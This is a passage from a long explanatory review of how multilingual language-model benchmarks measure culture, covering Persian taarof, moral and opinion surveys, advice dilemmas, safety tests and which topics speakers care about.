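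This design assumes that politeness is a strategy. The features come from that theory, and the raters had to imagine every request as an email from a co-worker. Because this instruction holds distance and power constant, the ratings mostly reflect wording. That is sensible for a study of English requests, but a classifier trained on the ratings can't learn that a sentence can suit a colleague but offend a professor. The corpus also leaves out offers, refusals and replies to compliments, the kinds of exchange in which the taxi passenger makes his mistake.

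Later models of politeness kept the same basic picture. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes models in which a speaker weighs accuracy against the listener's feelings and the wish to seem both kind and honest.

Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDiP*, tested how well a classifier trained on the English politeness ratings works in other languages. They collected requests from Wikipedia discussion pages in nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Tamil and Russian, and had native speakers rate 500 per language. Editors had written the requests in those languages, so translation could not distort them. A multilingual model trained only on English ratings averaged 80.8 percent accuracy, ranging from 66.8 percent in Russian to 86.8 percent in Hindi. People reached about 90 percent, and the model was at least ten points behind them in six of the nine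 languages.

Srinivasan and Choi suggest that this bears on the universality of politeness, but the way they chose their raters weakens the evidence. Candidates rated requests that the English-trained model had confidently labelled very polite or very impolite, and the researchers rejected candidates whose ratings differed greatly from the model's. The remaining raters were therefore more likely to agree with a model of American judgements. In four languages, researchers who knew the language checked some of the confident labels and found most correct, so the effect on obviously rude requests may be small. Wikipedia editors also share some habits whatever their language, which may weaken the evidence further.

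The study is more useful on the difference between politeness and formality. When the researchers used their politeness classifier to detect formality in other texts, it did worse than always guessing the more common label. For example, it labeled both a casual question and its formal rewrite, "Why do they attempt to sound British?", impolite. The two qualities are still related, since the classifier gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in about 70 percent of such pairs.

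### Testing taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, which supplies the context that the Stanford corpus holds fixed. Each of its 450 role-play scenarios gives the place, the two speakers' roles, some background and the user's words, and the model has to reply in its role. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up for coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. The answer key for each scenario is a rule like this one, so many different replies can satisfy it.

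Taarof is appropriate in 70 percent of the scenarios. In the rest it would be out of place, for example when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who might seem disrespectful by declining. The scenarios cover 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, payment and compliments. Depending on the scenario, the model has to start the ritual or recognise or return the other person's.

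The team took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 150 scenarios, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. GPT-4 also judged each reply with a yes or no, given the scenario and the rule. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text.

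For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the rule.

| Group | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
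| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in the last column are not good evidence that they could tell when taarof was out of place. In the paper's examples of such cases, the right reply is to accept. Anyone who accepted every offer with thanks would do well in that column and badly in the other, roughly as the models did.

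All five models did best with gifts. The paper suggests this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first, so the custom appears more often in training text. Requests and compliments were the hardest.

The researchers also ran Llama's replies through Intel's politeness classifier, Polite Guard. It rated 84.5 percent of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent followed the rule when taarof was appropriate, so at least 42.8 percent were polite but broke the rule. In one scenario, a fellow student praises Llama's handwriting. Llama thanks the student and mentions how much it has been practising. That would be good manners in much of the English-speaking world, but the Persian rule is to play the compliment down.

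This comparison covers one classifier and one small model, so the size of the gap may differ for others. The problem should still occur with any classifier that sees only the reply, because a friendly "thank you, I'd love some" doesn't show whether the speaker should have refused first.

### The judge and the answer key

GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones on 94 percent of a random sample of 50 replies. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 98 percent. Errors on this scale could not account for the main result, a 40-point gap between the models and native speakers, but they might explain small differences between models.

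A reply can also pass a yes-or-no check for the wrong reason. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o followed the rule 43.6 percent of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9 percent when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap. Some of the explanations relied on stereotypes. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because men customarily cover the meal, although the prompt had not assigned it a male role. Taarof calls for insisting regardless of the speakers' gender, so a reply like this can be marked correct without any understanding of the custom.

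The rules may be stricter than everyday practice. When taarof was appropriate, even the native speakers matched the answer key only 81.8 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may be careless answers, but others may come from people who would sincerely behave differently from what the handbooks prescribe. According to one of the paper's references, speakers sometimes reject the ritual at the outset so that the other person can answer honestly. The native speakers' score is therefore a more sensible target for a model than 100 percent, although eleven people are too few to show how the custom varies with age or region.

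Taarof also usually takes several turns, while each scenario asks for a single reply. A driver who really means to give the ride away will presumably insist, and the passenger has to judge when further refusal becomes rude. In the one scenario that comes close to this, a guest who is full has already declined chocolate a couple of times, and the host says "I won't take no for an answer." According to the answer key, the guest should now accept. A non-Iranian participant wrote "Excuse me? I said no!" In Brown and Levinson's terms, this participant heard the host's words as an attack on negative face, though an Iranian host would mean them as generosity.

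### Whether the models lacked the knowledge

The standard scenarios were in English, with instructions to reply in English. When the researchers translated them into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent in the cases that called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

This result is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 had learned a good deal about taarof but failed to apply it in English, even though the scenarios were explicitly set in Iran. In another experiment, removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek. Their correct English replies therefore probably came more from general politeness, such as modesty about a gift, than from anything they had learned about Iran.

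Native speakers reached 81.8 percent in the same English condition. They understood that the language of the exercise did not change the customs of the people in it. English could suggest that the speakers in Tehran are foreigners, who may be free to accept the coffee, but that reading does not fit the scenarios between a grandfather and a grandchild.

An English-language test of Iranian manners can therefore greatly underestimate how well a model serves people who write in Persian. The English score still matters for users who ask in English, such as a tourist or an emigrant's daughter who wants to know how to answer her uncle's invitation. A single benchmark score for "Persian culture" would hide the difference between these groups.

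Llama seems to have had less knowledge to draw on, but it improved quickly. On held-out scenarios, showing it 12 examples raised its score from 37.2 to 57.6 percent when taarof was appropriate. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies raised the score to 79.5 percent. The model also did slightly better where taarof was out of place, with 19 correct replies out of 27 instead of 17, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

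These gains probably overstate what the model learned. The training and test scenarios draw on the same list of customs, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the results. In one exchange that the paper presents as a success, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema. The trained model has learned to insist on paying, but the reason it gives, that the other friend is "a guest in our home", makes no sense at a cinema.

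The models date from 2024. Current ones are far more capable and may well do better in Persian, where the larger models gained most. Greater ability alone is less certain to fix the English result, because Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the highest score there.

### The user's own manners

Researchers have also studied how the politeness of a user's prompt affects the quality of the answer. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) wrote PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts range from friendly and deferential to blunt and rude, in categories drawn partly from Brown and Levinson. Five models answered every prompt after each of three kinds of earlier conversation, giving 22,500 answers.

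Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11 percent, but the best tone varied by language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Mehta and colleagues scored the answers on eight measures, including clarity, depth, readability and toxicity, but none covered whether a reply follows local custom. The results therefore don't show that the models have learned each culture's manners, since a clear and readable reply accepting the free taxi ride could score well on all eight.

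If models answer best when addressed deferentially in Hindi and assertively in Spanish, a parallel benchmark that translates one courteous English instruction into both languages doesn't use the best tone for either. Part of the parity gap could then come from the tone of the instructions.

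## Values: when the correct answer depends on whose norms are used

The taarof scenarios have an answer key because handbooks describe how Iranians refuse an offer. No handbook settles whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad to look after her parents, and people in one family may disagree about it. Judgements on such matters still enter benchmarks in three ways. A question may have a moral judgement as its keyed answer, a test may ask for a model's opinions and compare them with people's, and a scoring rule may reward or penalise replies according to what its designers consider helpful, harmful or well written.

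### Moral questions with an American answer key

Each item in MMLU's Moral Scenarios describes two actions in the first person and asks which is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the speaker drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other. The four options cover every combination of wrong and not wrong, so the model has to judge both actions correctly.

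A faithful translation keeps the reference to the US, so the item has the same correct answer in Swahili as in English, just as a question about Japan's ambulance number would. A model can give that answer without recommending the American standard. The translated item is a sound test of what Americans consider wrong, but it becomes misleading when someone takes the score as evidence of moral judgement that would suit Swahili speakers. Deleting the reference would be worse, because American norms would then determine the correct answer for everyone, and the question would no longer mention them.

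Many of the judgements would be the same elsewhere, but others depend more on place. Speeding through a residential area, for example, endangers people in any country. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) reproduces an item with two scenarios. In one, the speaker pretends to have a stomach ache to leave work early, and in the other, the speaker locks the parents' gun safe while they sleep. How bad the lie is may depend on what people think they owe an employer, and the second scenario is hard to picture where hardly any household owns a gun.

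Some researchers translate moral questions to test whether a model's judgement changes with the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) does this, and warns against treating the translated tests as representing the norms of each language community. As a check, it also uses UniMoral, which contains scenarios and judgements that people supplied separately in each language. Large differences between languages remained, so translation errors are probably not the whole explanation. But separately collected scenarios may also differ in difficulty, the usual drawback of locally written tests.

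*MET* (2026) adapts moral scenarios to each culture. People following its instructions check whether the situation could happen there and whether the characters' behaviour makes sense, and they revise details such as gestures and greetings. Adapting a story can also change its moral answer. For example, if a story about locking a gun safe became one about locking a drawer with the family's savings, locking it might look like an insult to the parents. Someone local would therefore have to judge the new version afresh.

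### Comparing a model's opinions with a country's

Researchers often test which opinions a model expresses by using surveys that people in many countries have already answered. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it.

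Suppose a question asks whether adults need their parents' consent to move to another city. In country A, 60 percent of people answer no, and in country B, 20 percent do. The model gives "no" a probability of 90 percent. The measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which for two sets of percentages is

distance = √(H(average) − ½H(model) − ½H(country))

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers divide. With two options and base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the split is even. The average of the model and country A is 75 percent "no". The entropy is 0.811 for the average, 0.469 for the model and 0.971 for the country, so the distance is √0.091, or 0.30, and the similarity is 0.70. The researchers then average the similarities over all questions.

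The table shows the result for both countries, along with two other invented models.

| Model's answers | Similarity to A (60% no) | Similarity to B (20% no) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% no | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Always no | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Half no, half yes | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The model that always answers no gives the majority answer in country A, but the one that answers at random gets a much higher similarity score. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers vary less than the population's, even if they match the majority's.

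The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested often strongly favored one answer. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. Of these three groups, the model was closest to Americans, but still far from them.

Across all questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages. Durmus and colleagues think the model's training is a likely reason, because most of the training text was in English and most of the people who rated the model's replies were North American.

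*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five OpenAI models in the study were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Its three nearest countries were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, so it would be wrong to call its values "American", though that word is more exact than "Western" for much of MMLU's content.

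The models were prompted to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. Taken literally, this means guessing how an average person would answer, and a well-informed guess would land near the middle of the map, not near Finland. The result may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of the average person as much as any opinion the models would express without that instruction.

When the prompt named a country to answer for, GPT-4o's answers moved closer to the real ones for 71 percent of countries. The distance between its answers and the real ones fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, perhaps because the model exaggerated what is typical of Finns. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which used a different survey, found that the models' answers for all countries lay close together near the middle of nearly every scale. The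 main fault on that survey was too little difference between countries rather than a pull towards the West.

### How far the survey results can be trusted

Small changes to a question's format can shift a model's answers substantially. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time, changing only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. Two teams could therefore ask the same model the same questions and match its answers to different parts of the world because one team listed "very important" first and the other last.

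Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In the original experiment, the model had to choose whose lives to save. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. The forced choices are therefore poor evidence of a settled view that some lives are worth less, though they may still matter for a system that has to choose in practice.

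Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map experiment with 12 models and 30 wordings of the prompt. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs for which it could be calculated. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved one model, Mistral 7B, by up to 2.41 units on the map, about as much as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the study by Tao and colleagues.

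The ratio weakens the finding of a Western lean less than it seems to, because it divides by the differences between models, not between countries. If repeated runs move an answer by 0.2 points, rewording moves it by 0.4, and the models differ from each other by 0.5, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.4) / 0.5 = 1.2. Answers to that question can't reliably distinguish one model from another, but if countries differ by 2 points, they may still distinguish the models as a group from Jordan. If all models shared exactly the same Western opinions, the ratio would be enormous because the models would barely differ from each other.

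The lean towards self-expression values reappeared with the neutral wording. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four Chinese ones. The other two models refused some questions, such as those on homosexuality and abortion in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence therefore supports a general tendency towards self-expression values, but not precise claims such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland".

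A model can also match a country's average answers without resembling the people who gave them. People's opinions on different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether the answers of four small models were correlated in the same way. Mistral 7B came as close to the American averages as Western countries come to each other, with a mean squared difference of 0.022. But its pattern of correlations between answers was 1.62 units away from the American one, while no two of the human populations compared were more than 0.95 apart. The close match on averages also depended on sampling from several likely next words. When the model always chose the most probable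 one, the mean squared difference rose to 0.188.

### Values in personal advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who studies Indonesia, describes one case in The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026). A friend had asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. The reply was fluent, but it put individual autonomy ahead of the consensus and social harmony that tend to matter more in Indonesian families.

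Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Indonesian concepts. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as shame or embarrassment, but which also includes an awareness of one's place among other people. A person might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders. Barkin reports in *AI's Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview* that the models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition, but when a scenario merely used the word, they treated *malu* as a private feeling to overcome by building confidence. As with taarof, the models had some of the relevant knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. But the article gives no counts and doesn't compare the replies with the advice Indonesians would give.

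In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, an eldest child who wants to move abroad, and a woman's career after her wedding. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist, which puts family, community and authority first) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country, taken from a related question in the World Values Survey. On the woman's career, for example, India's survey score is 2.08, so a reply rated 3.9 is 1.82 points more individualist than that score.

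The average gap between the advice scores and the survey scores was 0.76 points. It was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, and the paper concludes that the models give Western advice to people whose societies think differently. This calculation assumes that a 3 for a piece of advice means the same as a 3 on a survey question about divorce or obedience. Van de Vijver calls this scalar equivalence, and the study does not establish it. Germany's gap was 0.68, nearly as large as India's. If the two scales matched and the advice were simply Western, Germany's gap should have been much smaller.

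Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. That is possible, but Japan also had the highest survey score of the ten countries (4.07), so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice could also produce a negative gap there.

Comparisons between two sets of ratings are safer because any mismatch with the survey scale cancels out. When the prompt stated the user's country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. The change for GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. These effects are small, and the two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58. In this study, naming the country affected the advice more than changing the language did. *Multilingualism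 is a blind spot in AI systems*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, reports instead that the language of a prompt influenced answers more than an assigned nationality did. The two findings may not conflict, because the answers CWI describes concern economic policy, not family life.

To save effort, researchers often ask a model in English to answer as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this with eight models, 12 languages and 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. In one question, a boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply, translated into English, presented the criticism as a way to improve the relationship. When GPT-5.5 answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it told the boyfriend to take responsibility and stop defending himself. Across all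 the questions, models recommended confrontation more often when answering in English as native speakers than when answering in the other language.

The shortcut therefore can't replace a test in the language itself. Won and Hu also point out that neither method shows how Koreans would handle the boyfriend, since they didn't compare the replies with Korean speakers' own.

### What safety tests count as harmful

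The designers of a safety test typically choose a set of risky requests and a rule for deciding whether a reply is harmful. Translating the test carries those choices into every other language. Most of these designers work in English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main language technology conferences and workshops in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered only English, and 35 covered any other language. Over the five years of the review, about half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, as if their results applied to all languages.

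Whether language is harmful depends partly on where it is used. In South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly adopted Western values. A list of slurs translated from English would not contain it, and a safety filter would probably treat it only as the name of a fruit. Filters can also block harmless language. Yong and colleagues mention a vulgar Chinese word that can also express admiration for somebody's talent, so blocking every use of it would block compliments too.

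A shared definition of harm is still useful because some dangers, such as instructions for poisoning someone, are the same in every language. In figures reproduced by Yong and colleagues, Vicuna, an early open-weight model, had a harmlessness score of 94.0 in English but 18.4 in Bengali. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues report in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that harmful output rises from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Measuring these gaps required a common definition of harm. But a developer could close them completely and still miss the local insults, because the test doesn't include any.

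Scoring rules for helpfulness reflect values in the same way. To describe the advice in their study, Won and Hu had a model rate how much each reply supported problem solving, planning and similar steps. A benchmark that treated such ratings as a measure of quality would mark down a reply that suggested waiting until an aunt could raise the matter, even though that would be the best advice in some families.

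### Whose norms should count

Measuring advice against a country's average survey answer assumes that the average is the right target. By this standard, a model that encourages an Indian woman to keep working after her wedding gives badly adapted advice. But she may be asking because she wants to keep her job, and the average includes the views of people like the relatives who want her to stop.

Hershcovich and colleagues write that people deserve technology that suits their culture, and that it is dangerous for members of one culture to impose their values on another. But they also note that cultures contain attitudes that hurt some of their own members, and that software that preserves those attitudes leaves these people unprotected. A model that copied Hindi Wikipedia's usage, for instance, would use honorifics for a smaller share of women than of men. The paper advises developers to work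 with members of the culture, who can best judge which parts of it outsiders may challenge. This is sensible, but it leaves open which members to ask, and young wives may give different answers from their mothers-in-law.

Universalists hold that some standards apply to everyone, whatever the local majority thinks. Their best argument is that the people a norm harms also belong to the culture and often reject the norm. Deferring to "the culture" can then mean siding with its more powerful members. Anthropic took a step towards universalism by drawing some of the training principles for the model in GlobalOpinionQA from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But standards that most countries accept are usually very general. The Declaration requires the free consent of both spouses, which rules out forced marriage but doesn't settle how much weight a daughter should give to a match her parents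 propose. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide that, and will probably rely on the norms they grew up with.

Pluralists think there are several reasonable ways to weigh goods such as independence, loyalty and respect for parents, and no neutral way to rank them. A son who moves home to nurse his father and a son who pays for a nurse may both be acting well. Pluralists can still condemn a custom that sacrifices somebody's basic interests, unlike people who think whatever a society accepts is right. But pluralists then have to say where reasonable variation ends, and for this they need something like the universalists' minimum.

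Pluralists and universalists would agree on more benchmark items than their positions suggest. Both would fail a reply that helped parents force their daughter to marry, and neither would require a single correct answer on whether she should agree to meet the man. They disagree on cases in between. When a husband's family expects his wife to give up her job, a pluralist may see one of several acceptable ways to divide duties, while a universalist may see unequal treatment. No scoring method can remove that disagreement, so a benchmark that includes such cases should state which position its answer key is based on.

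Often a country has no single view for a model to respect. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 culture benchmarks and criticised the habit of treating countries as cultures and assuming consensus where people disagree. In one example from GlobalOpinionQA, a model treated Russians as uniformly conservative on a question that divides them. In the survey, 42 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable and about 31 percent called it unacceptable, roughly the same share as among Americans. When prompted to answer as a Russian would, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "acceptable" 0.5 percent.

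### One answer, a distribution or a stated norm

AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record such disagreement and accept several correct answers. One way is to use the survey percentages as the answer key, which suits questions about what people think. For example, the answer that about a third of Russians disapprove of sex before marriage is correct regardless of who asks or in what language.

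They suit advice much less well. Suppose 60 percent of a population think that adults should ask their parents before moving away, and 40 percent think they need not. A model would match this distribution perfectly if it told a random 60 percent of users to ask and the rest that they need not. Its answers would represent the population fairly as a whole, but a user who rejects the majority view would have a 40 percent chance of getting a suitable answer.

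Another option is to judge an answer relative to a norm that the question states. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, built a test of this kind with 2,633 short situations, based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. It gets one of three kinds of help:

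- the exact rule, here that guests should leave a little food to show appreciation
- a general value and the country, here respect for the host's effort, and Egypt
- only the country

Under the exact rule, the correct answer is that Michael's behaviour is unacceptable, whether or not all Egyptians follow the rule. Even when given the rule, the best models got less than 82 percent right, compared with 95.6 percent for people. Given only a value and a country, the models scored below 60 percent, while people stayed above 90. The human scores come from a few graduate students, and the score above 90 covers only 36 situations from three countries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do much better, at least when they have the rule.

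The easiest version mostly tests whether a model can apply a rule it has just read. This skill is modest, but it is the one that a user who rejects local custom needs. If she says that her family expects her to live at home and she doesn't want to, a good reply has to take both facts into account. A benchmark could test this by pairing questions from users in the same country who want opposite things, and checking whether the advice changes. In the version that names only the country, Rao and colleagues again have to assume a national consensus, which may be harmless for table manners but would not be for marriage.

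Testing whether a model applies a given norm also can't show whether it would object to a harmful one. If the norm is that a wife needs her husband's permission to leave the house, a model that marks her going to the market without it as unacceptable has applied the norm correctly. Minimum standards that should hold everywhere, such as refusing to help someone lock her in, have to be tested with separate questions that have one correct answer, whatever the local norm.

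Most users don't say which norms they follow. The most useful reply may then be to ask what their family expects, or to outline the options and how relatives might react to each. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for such a reply, whichever answer it counts as correct. Grading criteria like those in IndQA could give credit for it, if their writers included people who disagree with each other about the answer.

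## Aboutness: which subjects speakers want to ask about

A benchmark can give credit for every reasonable answer and still ask questions that hardly interest the people whose language it tests. Hershcovich and colleagues call this problem aboutness. Philosophers use the same word for the link between a sentence and its subject matter, so for them "The mayor opened the bridge" is about a mayor and a bridge, whoever reads it. In cross-cultural research, the question is whether readers care about mayors and bridges, so "topic salience" would be a clearer name.

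Salience also differs from the knowledge that a question takes for granted. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) gives "How far is Uranus from Earth?" as an example of the simple questions in earlier multilingual tests. This question requires no American facts and has the same answer everywhere, but a test made up of such questions would contain nothing about school fees, local elections or the price of rice. Beer reviews have the same weakness. A model can tell whether the reviewer liked the beer without knowing anything about breweries, so an annotator looking for hidden American knowledge could pass every review in the set.

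Translated questions still reflect the interests of the people who first asked them. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) examined MKQA, a translated set of 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google in English. Its questions cover the American television series *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty*, but not Bollywood or other regional shows.

Some subjects exist everywhere but matter more to some people than to others. Hershcovich and colleagues mention a sentiment analysis test that uses texts from American websites about cameras, laptops, restaurants and films. They remark that restaurants are more important to Copenhagen hipsters than to the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. They attribute such differences to living conditions, which make weather and pasture vital subjects for people who keep livestock, and to fashion, which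 promotes other subjects.

### What speakers choose, and where it comes from

In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) asked people directly what they care about to build MaRVL, a test in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. Earlier tests of this kind took their subjects from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose categories come from WordNet, a database of English words. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in common use, 147 are kinds of dog.

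For MaRVL, five native speakers each of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish named five to ten things from their culture in each of 18 fields, such as musical instruments. The things had to be common and preferably concrete, which kept out most folklore. The researchers kept the most popular choices in each field, provided at least two people had named them, which left 86 to 96 concepts per language. For 72 percent of these concepts, at least three of the five speakers had named the same thing, so the lists reflect more than one person's taste. Other speakers found the benchmark's photographs and wrote its sentences.

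The original MaRVL paper reports that 21.1 percent of the dataset's concepts had no match in WordNet, slightly below the quarter cited by Hershcovich and colleagues. The share ranges from 8.0 percent in Swahili to 30.2 percent in Tamil. The missing concepts include Turkish oil wrestling, the Chinese courtyard house called *siheyuan*, and *dosa*, a South Indian pancake. A test that takes its subjects from WordNet omits these concepts, even when English speakers have a word for them, as they do for dosa. It can also omit many of the other 79 percent, because a concept with an English name isn't necessarily likely to appear in an English test.

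Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the subjects separately from the effect of changing the language. They had the Chinese part of MaRVL translated into English by hand. Models that scored about 73 percent on a similar English test, where guessing yields 50 percent, scored about ten points lower on this translation. They also translated 1,000 items of the English test into Chinese, and the scores of two multilingual models fell by 16 points. Unfamiliar subjects and images therefore seem to have lowered scores more than half as much as an unfamiliar language did, although the MaRVL sentences may have been harder. Results from 2021 models are of little use for judging current ones, but the design is still a good way to separate the two effects.

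Asking speakers is slow, and a developer may want to check a dataset that already exists. Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, use the places connected with a text as a rough sign of whose interests it reflects. Their program finds the people, places and organisations that a dataset names, looks them up in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and assigns them to countries. Albert Einstein, for example, counts for both Germany and the United States, because he was born in one and died in the other. The main measure is

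in-country share = names linked to countries where many people speak the language / all names linked to any country

In the Swahili part of MasakhaNER, a dataset for African languages, this share was only about 17 percent. In the Dholuo part, more than 80 percent of the names had a link to Kenya, where Dholuo is spoken.

Faisal and colleagues also compared the English questions in four datasets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. For SQuAD and MLQA, people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. For TyDi QA, people saw the start of an article and wrote questions about what they wanted to know.

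| Dataset | In-country share | Countries with no names |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi QA (English part) | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | 53% | 80 |

The real searches had by far the highest share. The TyDi QA figure is more surprising, because its writers could ask whatever they liked. Starting from a Wikipedia article probably steered them towards subjects Wikipedia covers.

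The in-country share has limits. An English dataset that named only Americans would score 100 percent, which is why Faisal and colleagues also compare the names with where speakers live. India, for instance, ranks third in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD. A local name doesn't guarantee a local interest. The rewritten sentences in *Cultivar* would score well on this measure, although their subjects still come from the English originals. Conversely, a Kenyan football fan's question about an English club lowers the share, and a question about the price of rice may contain no name at all.

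The size of a country's economy accounted for 51 to 56 percent of the variation in how often countries appeared in the four question datasets, population for 27 to 40 percent, and distance from the places where people speak the language for less than 8 percent. The economic pattern was as strong in Natural Questions as in the others, so real searches also favour rich countries. People everywhere may be curious about rich countries, or people in rich countries may do more of the searching.

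Developers seldom record which country a dataset represents. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) examined 13,462 dataset records from research papers on language technology and found explicit evidence of a represented country in only 18.2 percent, or 26.0 percent when they included indirect evidence. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records, most datasets about the country had no domestic institution among their producers. Researchers from those countries may have worked on these datasets while abroad, but someone choosing a "Spanish" benchmark often cannot find out whether anyone from Bolivia helped choose its subjects.

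### Local questions in 31 languages

Page visits are a more direct sign of interest than place names. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), both at Meta, used page visits to build *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark with 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English. They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language between 2016 and 2021. Annotators rated passages from these pages from 1, for subjects such as a local radio station, to 5, for worldwide celebrities such as Cristiano Ronaldo. The researchers kept only passages rated 3 or lower, where 3 meant that the subject was well known in one country but not abroad.

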